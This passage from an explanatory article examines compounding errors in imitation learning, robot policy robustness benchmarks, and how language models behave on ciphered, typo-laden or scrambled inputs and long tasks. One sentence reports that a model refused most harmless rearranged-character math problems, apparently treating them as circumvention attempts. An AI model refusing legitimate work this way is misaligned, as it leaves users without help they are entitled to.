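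| Foster and colleagues | Recordings of the expert | Exact imitation is possible, the expert is deterministic and one policy covers all steps | None if a run's total cost is bounded, linear if every step can cost something |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Recordings of the expert | Continuous actions, simple policies and unknown dynamics | Exponential in the worst case |

The exponential result also has limits. A learner could avoid exponential growth in error, at least in principle, if it knew how the system responds to actions or had demonstrations covering a wide enough spread of situations around the expert's usual path. More complicated policies can also avoid it if the system is stable without control. If the system isn't stable, no method that relies only on the expert's ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

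### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that two techniques robotics engineers already used can each prevent errors from growing exponentially under suitable conditions.

The first is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again. Observing less often can help because a cloned policy was trained on few examples of being slightly off course, so its reactions to its own small errors can make them larger. If the system is stable by itself, errors shrink while the policy isn't reacting to them.

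In a simplified example, a step taken just after the policy observes its state multiplies the deviation by 1.5, and all other steps halve it. If the policy observes its state before every step, a small deviation grows more than 3,300-fold over 20 steps. If it observes its state before every fourth step, the deviation shrinks to about 0.19 times its size every four steps, and almost none remains after 20.

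This benefit depends on the system being stable. Many robot arms are stable because the learned policy only chooses where the hand should go, and a fast conventional controller moves it there and corrects disturbances on the way. But the policy can't respond to anything that happens during a chunk, such as a cup slipping.

Chunking is not enough when the system is unstable on its own. In the second technique, engineers add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The recordings then show the expert correcting small deviations in many directions, including those in which a cloned policy's errors would otherwise grow.

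Zhang and colleagues found that, in theory, one round of such data collection is enough and the expert doesn't need to label the policy's own mistakes. With a simulated running robot, large enough disturbances worked about as well as more elaborate interactive methods. With a simulated humanoid robot, the simple method was more reliable than DAgger, partly because poor early policies led DAgger to collect unhelpful data.

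Less skilled demonstrators can also provide variety. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, add recordings from novices, imperfect experts or partly trained programs to the expert's demonstrations. A second network estimates how expert-like each recorded step is, and training gives more weight to the steps it rates higher. They report that their method was more robust than existing ones in simulations with added noise.

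### Copying an effect as if it were a cause

A cloned policy can fail badly even when its test error is tiny and the task allows it to recover from mistakes. In 2019, Pim de Haan and colleagues described one way this happens and named it causal confusion. In their example, a driving policy's input includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on and may not learn to brake for pedestrians.

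If the expert brakes for 20 consecutive frames out of every 400, and the light follows the brake with a delay of one frame, the rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame afterwards, so it is 99.5% accurate. A policy that detects pedestrians and is right 98% of the time would score lower in a test. But when the brake-light rule drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the car never brakes and the light never comes on.

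The light is a shortcut, like the grass behind the cows. The grass becomes misleading when someone uses the classifier in a new region, but the light does so as soon as the policy takes control, even on the same road in the same weather, because the policy's own actions now determine whether it comes on.

More recordings of the same kind would only confirm the rule. Hiding the light would help, but the policy could get much the same information from a fall in speed across recent images. DAgger addresses the cause more directly because the expert would label situations where a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off.

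Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, study a related problem in which the expert responds to something the learner cannot see. For instance, an experienced driver can sense how slippery the road is, but the learner has only indirect, noisy signs of this, such as wheel slip. These signs are useful while conditions stay the same. But if a different car measures wheel slip differently, a policy that relies on the old readings will make systematic errors, and more demonstrations from the first car will not remove them.

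Their alternative is to find the action the expert would take most often in a given visible situation, averaged over all the hidden conditions. This choice doesn't change when a sensor changes, and they give conditions under which engineers can work it out from recordings. The method was more robust than behaviour cloning in tests that combined real intensive-care records with simulated elements. Its drawback is that a policy that ignores signs of ice cannot slow down for it.

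Robots can also come to rely too much on their own posture. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, studied models trained to pick up objects that stay still. The demonstrations all begin with the arm in about the same posture and the object in one of many places. Later in each demonstration, the arm is reaching toward the object, so its posture indicates where the object is. The model has no examples of the arm reaching toward a place where the object isn't.

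Park and colleagues moved the object at different stages and measured how much the planned grasp moved with it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). One model averaged 0.885 when they moved the object at the start and 0.063 when they moved it after 48 actions. In another task, moving the object at the start never caused a failure. When they moved it after 24 actions, before the robot had touched anything, the two models they tested succeeded in only 66.7% and 72.9% of trials. Both models still succeeded in every trial where the object stayed in place.

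The models could see the new position, but replanning more often helped little. When one model replanned every 8 actions instead of every 24, its success with moving objects rose from 10.0% to 13.0% on one task and from 33.3% to 38.5% on another, differences small enough to be chance. Park and colleagues did better by predicting where the object would be and giving the model an edited image that showed the object there and the robot in its familiar starting posture. This helped because the model still had the skill but could use it only from a familiar posture.

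### Learning when to stop

When a policy can't act reliably, stopping may be safer. McCarthy complained that expert systems usually failed to recognise their own limitations. Ordinary behaviour cloning has the same weakness, since it chooses an action in every situation, however strange. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) presents a method for settings where the environment changes after training.

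The learner receives full recordings of an expert in the old environment, but its recordings of the same expert in the new environment show only the situations, not the actions. Dashcam videos from a new city, for example, show where good drivers went but not how they moved the wheel.

Many policies usually fit the old demonstrations equally well, which is the underspecification discussed earlier. The method, SeqRejectron, chooses one of these policies to act and several others as validators. At every step, it compares the actions they choose and stops at the first disagreement, because if policies that all fit the demonstrations choose different actions, the demonstrations don't determine what the expert would do.

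The method needs few validators, and the number does not depend on the length of the task or the number of possible policies. Suppose it draws 20 validators at random from some collection of policies, and the expert's policy is another random draw from the same collection. By symmetry, the chance that the expert's policy is the first of the 21 to disagree with the acting policy is at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%. In the other cases, the system stops no later than the point where it would have departed from the expert. The expert's policy is not a random draw, but Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to show that there is a way of choosing validators that works about as well no matter which of the policies that fit the recordings is the expert's.

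The resulting system rarely stops in the old environment. In the new one, until it stops, it performs on average nearly as well as the expert would over the same period. The guarantee does not limit how often the system stops in the new environment, and if everything there is unfamiliar, it may stop at once. The guarantee also leaves out the consequences of stopping, which may be minor for a car that can pull over but could be very serious for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

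### Robots in changed scenes

The theory shows what can go wrong, but the size of the losses has to be measured in tests. Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible differences in where the objects start. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do in other conditions.

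In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time and tested ten models. The table gives success rates for seven of them. The version of OpenVLA-OFT in the third row has no camera on the robot's wrist, and the one in the fourth row was trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Different starting posture | Layout changed | Instruction reworded | New background |
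|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 92.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all tasks | 97.6% | 57.9% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 63.3% | 67.7% |
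| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% |

Moving the main camera or changing the robot's starting posture hurt performance the most. A wrist camera helped a lot when the main camera moved, because its view of the hand and the object stayed much the same. Among layout changes, several models still performed well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object was in a new position.

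The models seemed to handle rewording fairly well, but this was partly because they made little use of the instruction, so it is weak evidence that they could follow one. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object.

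Zhou and colleagues found the same behaviour in three models. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, a robot still closed its gripper on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made almost the same movements as before. The 0.0% success rate in the paper's abstract overstates the collapse. On one group of tasks with objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero, but π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

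Newer models' success rates fall much less when the tasks are changed. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded on 96.75% of the original tasks and 80.03% of the LIBERO-Plus versions, without extra training for them. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% and 87.8% for its model, and a score about two points lower for π0.5 on the changed tasks. The improvement is greatest for a changed starting posture, where the best of Fei and colleagues' ten models scored 50.3% and the ΔWAM model scored 96.2%. Changes of camera angle and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult.

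These are the developers' own results in simulation. The ΔWAM model's failure rate is still nearly seven times as high on the changed tasks (12.2%) as on the original ones (1.8%). But the collapses of 2025 came from particular models and training methods, and copying an expert does not make them inevitable.

If accumulated errors explained the losses in *RoboSeed*, success should fall most on long tasks. It fell by 16.5 percentage points on LIBERO's long tasks, compared with 11.1, 16.6 and 22.2 points on the other three groups. This is only a rough check, because the groups differ in other ways, but it suggests that much of the loss comes from the changed scene itself, which is unfamiliar to the robot from the first step.

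Varied demonstrations should help more than repeated ones. A thousand recordings from one camera angle don't show how the scene looks from another, and Park and colleagues' robots lacked demonstrations of particular combinations of posture and object position. Fei and colleagues conclude that models with more diverse training are more robust, citing π0 and π0-FAST, but their figures only partly support this. π0-FAST lost relatively little when the camera moved, but π0 lost 78 points, and both had lower success rates than OpenVLA-OFT under most of the changes. Training OpenVLA-OFT on all four groups of tasks made it no more robust overall, perhaps because all the groups use similar scenes.

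The models in these comparisons also differ in size, design and cameras, which makes the effect of varied data hard to isolate. A better test would train the same model several times on the same number of demonstrations, drawn from one, ten or a hundred scenes, and then test each version in a scene absent from all the training data.

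## Traces of text prediction in language models

Language models are also first trained to imitate human text, but users then give them tasks where the likelihood of a piece of text is irrelevant. If that early training still influences the models, they should do better on these tasks when the right answer is a likely string of words.

Some researchers think this influence accounts for most of what looks like reasoning. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which tested models on deterministic games, concludes that their apparent reasoning is "largely a byproduct of high-probability mode following". On this view, a model commits to one probable course of action and succeeds only if that happens to be the solution. The strongest version of this view is that language models only match patterns. If so, they should fail whenever the right answer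 is improbable or the question looks unfamiliar.

### Why a likely answer is easier

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Only one message fits each coded text, so it should not matter whether the message is a common sentence or a strange one.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, use Bayes' theorem to explain why it might matter anyway. A model that predicts text looks for the output with the highest probability given the input, and

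P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely the message is as text in general. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every message except the right one, so the second has no effect. A neural network's estimates are rarely perfect, so several candidates keep some probability, and the second factor helps decide between them.

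One of the test messages was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's decoding favours "chanted" over "changed" by 20 to 1. If the two words were equally likely in that sentence, the model would give "chanted" a probability of about 95%. But if "changed" is 100 times as likely there, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of "changed", which is the wrong answer GPT-4 gave. A model that decoded more accurately, with odds of 1,000 to 1, would favour "chanted" by 10 to 1. Better decoding therefore reduces the effect, but it can return on harder messages.

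Relying on likelihood is sensible for most text, where a smudged word is probably the one that fits the sentence. When a model decodes a cipher, the same approach can lead to the wrong answer.

By the same reasoning, models should do worse on rare tasks, since they have had few examples to learn the first factor from. Unlikely inputs should matter less, because neural networks can often handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

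### From GPT-4 to o1

McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly decoded messages whose letters had been shifted by 13 places 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13% of the time when it was an improbable one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. In a letter-counting example from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

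Rare tasks were also harder. People on the internet often hide spoilers with a cipher that shifts each letter by 13, and shifts of 1 and 3 are common too. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with these three shifts, but fewer than 3% with any other. It decoded one message with a shift of 10 as "To be or not to be". Claude 3 handled some of the rare shifts well, but still had a peak in accuracy at 13. As predicted, the probability of the input made little difference on most tasks.

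McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others. They asked models for answers directly, and they acknowledge that prompting a model to work in steps can make it much more accurate. Their results also count against the claim that language models only produce likely text, because such a system would almost never recover the exact words of a scrambled sentence. GPT-4 must therefore have been decoding letters in the 13% of cases it got right.

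A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason in steps before answering. It reports that o1 did much better than earlier models but showed the same pattern. On the cipher, o1's accuracy was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. On all four tasks in this part of the study, it also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

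The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared. o1 scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, though the rarer task took far more tokens. The gap returned on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. This fits the calculation above, in which better decoding hides the influence of likelihood without removing it.

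The o1 tests used a version from September 2024, so their figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in 2026. *CipherBank* (2025) found that all the models it tested still made many errors with names on two of its ciphers. The theory would predict this because names are hard to guess from context, but the errors could have other causes. A direct replication would compare probable and improbable messages of the same length in a current model.

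### Typos, padding and paraphrases

If models depend on familiar text, they should also lose accuracy when someone rewrites a question without changing its answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested this with two commercial models and six open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests of knowledge, mathematics and logic in four ways:

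- Word-level changes added typos or extra spaces, split or merged words, or deleted common words such as "of".
- Padding put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation added a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing replaced the question with a rewording by GPT-4o.

A change counted as preserving the meaning if the right answer stayed the same and the question still contained the information needed to find it. An AI judge checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level changes and found five failures, including one that broke up the phrase "greater than". Human annotators agreed with the judge 94% of the time. Some changes were more than slight, however, because the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, although the program left equations alone.

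The table gives each model's average accuracy on the original questions and the percentage points it lost under the most damaging change in each group.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
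| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The loss averaged over the four groups was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.1 for GPT-5 and between 3.6 and 11.5 for the open-weight models. These figures overstate the typical loss because they use the worst change in each group. The mean loss over all six word-level changes was 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5.

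Every model lost between 6 and 10 points under its worst word-level change, so larger and more capable models were little better protected against such changes. Padding affected the commercial models much less than the others. Adding quotation marks around the prompts caused the largest loss in the table, 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that having a language model reword the questions may make them easier by standardising the language.

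Some of the losses were much larger when models had to write code. Qwen3 32B solved 37.2% of the problems in a programming test as originally written and 0.9% after word-level changes. Models copied the broken words into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so even programs with correct logic could not run. This looks like a direct trace of text prediction, because text with broken words usually goes on containing them. The drop in score is weaker evidence that the models could not work out the solutions.

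### Hard questions and sensitive questions

A model's score on a test varies partly because some questions are harder for it than others and partly because the wording affects its answers. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues let *Y* be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and split its variance over questions *D* and wordings *P*:

Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)]

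If a model answers question *i* correctly under a fraction *p*ᵢ of the wordings, the first term is the variance of *p*ᵢ across questions. The second term is the average across questions of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), a quantity that is zero when the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total. It was roughly half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

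A model can have a high brittleness score even if wording changes few of its answers. Suppose model A always answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right under half the wordings. Its brittleness score is 20%. Model B always answers 96 correctly and gets the other four right under half the wordings. Its score is 51%, although wording affects fewer than half as many of its answers. B's score is higher because there are no questions that it always gets wrong. Guessing also raises the score, since a model that doesn't know an answer may pick a different option when the wording changes.

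Changes in wording also affected how the models ranked. A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. On average, Qwen3 8B was 2.8 points ahead of Qwen3 4B on the original questions but 6.5 points behind when the prompt was in quotation marks. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation changed the order much less. Rankings that depend on a few points are therefore weak evidence of which model is better, especially if the test uses only one format.

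Written reasoning gave little protection against typos, deleted words or extra spaces in a question. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, these changes lowered its accuracy from 93.0% to 90.6%, a loss of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 points when it answered without written reasoning. An AI judge also rated the reasoning slightly lower on the changed questions, and better reasoning correlated with more correct answers.

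Without written reasoning, the model's accuracy on unaltered questions was 92.0% in this comparison but 78.6% in the main results. The comparison pooled the questions differently and left out those where a program could not extract an answer, so some of the losses in the main results may be failures to answer in the expected format.

The study has other limits. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may explain why it scored lower than Qwen3 4B on the original questions, so its losses may not apply to settings with more reasoning. Each model answered each version of a question only once, so the estimate of sensitivity to wording may count some random variation in the answers, which is why Romanou and colleagues describe it as an upper limit. Harsher changes to the questions would also have produced higher brittleness scores.

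These results show that models depend on surface details that should not matter, but not that they depend only on those details. Claude Opus 4.5 still answered 74.4% of the questions correctly in the typo condition, down from 78.6%.

### Competition problems in unfamiliar formats

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much more drastic changes. They applied 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition:

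- Three added double negatives ("not not"), swapped words for their opposites, or wrapped terms in meaningless symbols.
- Three mixed the problem with a second one, alternating lines, words or single characters.
- Three reversed the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word.
- Four arranged the characters in a grid, for example in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle.

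A short program could reverse each transformation exactly, so no information was lost. For all but the double negatives, the prompt also included an explanation of the rule and an instruction to restore the original problem before solving it. A person could also reverse the transformations with pen and paper, though slowly.

Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, mainly because the model refused most of the problems with rearranged characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat them as attempts to get around its rules. A refusal is still a failure for the user, because the change of format was harmless, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

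The five open-weight models did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%. Qwen3 30B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored zero both when the characters of two problems alternated and when the text followed a zigzag. Some formats were hard even for the frontier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 30B dropped from 16% to about 1% with the same change.

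Scrambling the letters causes part of the difficulty by breaking familiar tokens into unfamiliar pieces. The limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer may also contribute, since unfinished answers counted as wrong. On the rectangle problems, the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none.

GPT-5.4's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only match surface patterns. The scrambled problems look nothing like ordinary text, and the model had to apply an explicit rule before it could start on the mathematics. But the original problems were public, so the model might have recognised one from a few decoded words and recalled its answer. Repeating the test with unpublished problems would rule this out. The decoded text is also ordinary English and mathematics, and its high probability could have helped the model restore it, so this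 test does not replace a cipher test with improbable answers.

The results for the open-weight models support a weaker version of the claim, that their skill in mathematics depends heavily on the usual format. But these models presumably began with text prediction, as GPT-5.4 did, so text prediction alone does not explain why the two differ.

### How both studies can be right

Romanou and colleagues stress that frontier models remain brittle, while Golikov and colleagues describe most of them as resilient. Their figures are closer than these descriptions suggest. Excluding Claude's refusals, the average losses were 2.6 and 5.1 points in the first study and 3% and 8% in the second. A five-point loss is large when comparing two models that are three points apart, but small next to the complete failure someone might have expected on scrambled text.

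The test conditions also differed. GPT-5.4, in the second study, ran at its highest reasoning setting and could spend thousands of tokens restoring a problem, while GPT-5, in the first, ran with minimal reasoning. The second study's instructions explained almost every transformation, but nothing in the first told the model that a question contained errors. Golikov and colleagues' transformations were also all reversible, whereas the typos and deletions could permanently remove clues. A model can therefore be good at undoing a strange format when it has the rule and enough time, yet still make mistakes on a badly typed question that it answers immediately.

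Written reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, so it may not fully explain the better results. Testing one model at several reasoning settings on both sets of changes, with and without an explanation of each change, would show how much each factor matters.

### Earlier problems in the same context

A model can also lose accuracy on an unaltered problem. Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated competition problems in one prompt, asked the model to solve them in order, and scored only the last. All the open-weight models they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when others came before it. The frontier models lost less accuracy, but because of the cost, the researchers tested them only on single problems and on sequences of four.

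Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it produces a new one. For each new token *t*, the model gives every available token *j* a weight *A*(*t*, *j*), and the weights add up to 1. The share of attention that goes to a region *R* of the text, such as the earlier problems and their solutions, is

Σ *A*(*t*, *j*) over all *j* in *R*

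The researchers averaged this share over the tokens of the last solution in several of the smaller models. In the middle and late layers, between 10% and 16.5% of attention went to the earlier, irrelevant problems. They call this "intra-query attention dilution" and argue that it is a structural limitation of standard attention.

The fall in accuracy is better established than this explanation. A model could give some attention to irrelevant text without making more mistakes, and the text before the last problem was also much longer than usual, which could itself have lowered accuracy. Replacing the earlier problems with equally long text that contained no reasoning would help separate the effects of length and reasoning. Wrong answers to the earlier problems might lower accuracy further, which the next section covers.

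This result is more about reliability than about the pattern-matching claim. The last problem was worded ordinarily, and the models could often solve such problems when given them one at a time, so they had the ability but did not always use it successfully. Users can avoid the loss on unrelated problems by starting a new conversation for each one. The steps of one long problem depend on one another, so a model that cleared its context between steps would have to carry forward a summary. Golikov and colleagues recommend designs that do this but leave open how much work a model should do between resets.

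## Whether errors accumulate over long tasks

In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that language models are doomed because they generate text from their own earlier output. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and nothing later can bring it back. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

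LeCun argued that if each token a language model generates has an independent probability *e* of making the answer wrong, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which falls exponentially with length. Training can reduce *e*, but he argued that it cannot eliminate it. The argument is closely related to the result that mistakes can compound when a policy is trained to imitate an expert.

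### Two readings of one formula

The formula applies equally to the steps of a task, such as the actions of an agent (a language model connected to tools that let it act).

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Length with an 80% chance | Length with an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 223 steps | 693 steps |
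| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps |

The table supports LeCun's pessimism, because a long enough task will probably fail at any fixed error rate. But it also shows that small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times as long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, develop the second reading. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the length at which it succeeds with probability *s* is

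*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

Doubling the length of task a model can complete requires roughly halving its error rate per step. A model with 99% accuracy per step has to reach 99.5%, then 99.75%, then 99.875%. On a test of single steps, these gains would look smaller and smaller, even though each one roughly doubled the length of task the model could complete.

The arithmetic is correct in both readings, but the formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant and that the model never corrects one. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide that states the independence assumption. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra can be right and still be a poor model of the systems people use.

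### Mistakes that can be undone

The assumption that models never correct themselves is the easiest to reject. A model that works through a problem in writing can notice a wrong estimate and revise it, so the chance of error can go down as well as up. A commenter makes this reply in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that models routinely write coherent texts of thousands of tokens. If each token carried a 1% chance of irreversible failure, only about one 1,000-token answer in 23,000 would survive. However, coherent text can still be wrong, and a model might produce it by making very few errors rather than by correcting them.

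Even a modest ability to correct mistakes changes the result. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps and, while it is wrong, has a 20% chance per step of finding and repairing the mistake. The chance that it is on track at any given step then levels off at about 95%, however long the task is. If one mistake in a hundred cannot be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file, that chance again declines exponentially, but it takes about 7,000 steps to fall to 50%, compared with 69 steps without correction.

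There is some evidence that AI systems have become better at recovering from errors. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared transcripts of failed attempts by GPT-4 and a later model. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked.

### When a model sees its own errors

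Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. To isolate the ability to carry out a plan, they chose a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3 32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, although the task hardly seemed to need their extra knowledge.

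The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't simply an early mistake carrying through to later totals.

Accuracy may have fallen because the text grew longer, which may also contribute to the losses on later problems described in the previous section, or because of the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen fraction of the answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an entirely correct record, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length did matter. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

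Increasing model size solved only the first problem. With a correct record, models of over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. This is expected of a text predictor, because a transcript full of wrong sums most likely continues with another wrong sum.

Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have weakened the models' tendency to continue the text in the most likely way, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that didn't think first, which gives the second explanation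 some direct support. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully remove the effect.

Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one turn. The researchers measured the largest number of words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six, while R1, its thinking counterpart, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps.

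These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task that a short program could do perfectly. METR would not count such a task as long in its own tests, because the list could be split among several workers. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, but they present it as an observation about current models, not a permanent property of the technology.

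### A half-life for AI agents

METR's measurements cover more varied work, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it, and typically runs each agent six times per task. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

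P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls around *h*. Task length is the time a person would need. When an agent with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it usually does so much faster than a person would.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, a constant hazard rate, because a longer task contains more steps that could each end the attempt. This is LeCun's formula in continuous time:

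P(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of it. An agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

Ord's curve fitted the early data well, but it predicts 80% horizons three times shorter than the 50% ones, and METR found them four to six times shorter. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant hazard implies. Figures from real work also suggest a more gradual decline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, which would give 21% for tasks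 of four to eight hours, but the estimate for those was 35%.

By 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate declines as a task goes on.

### Why the curve cannot settle the matter

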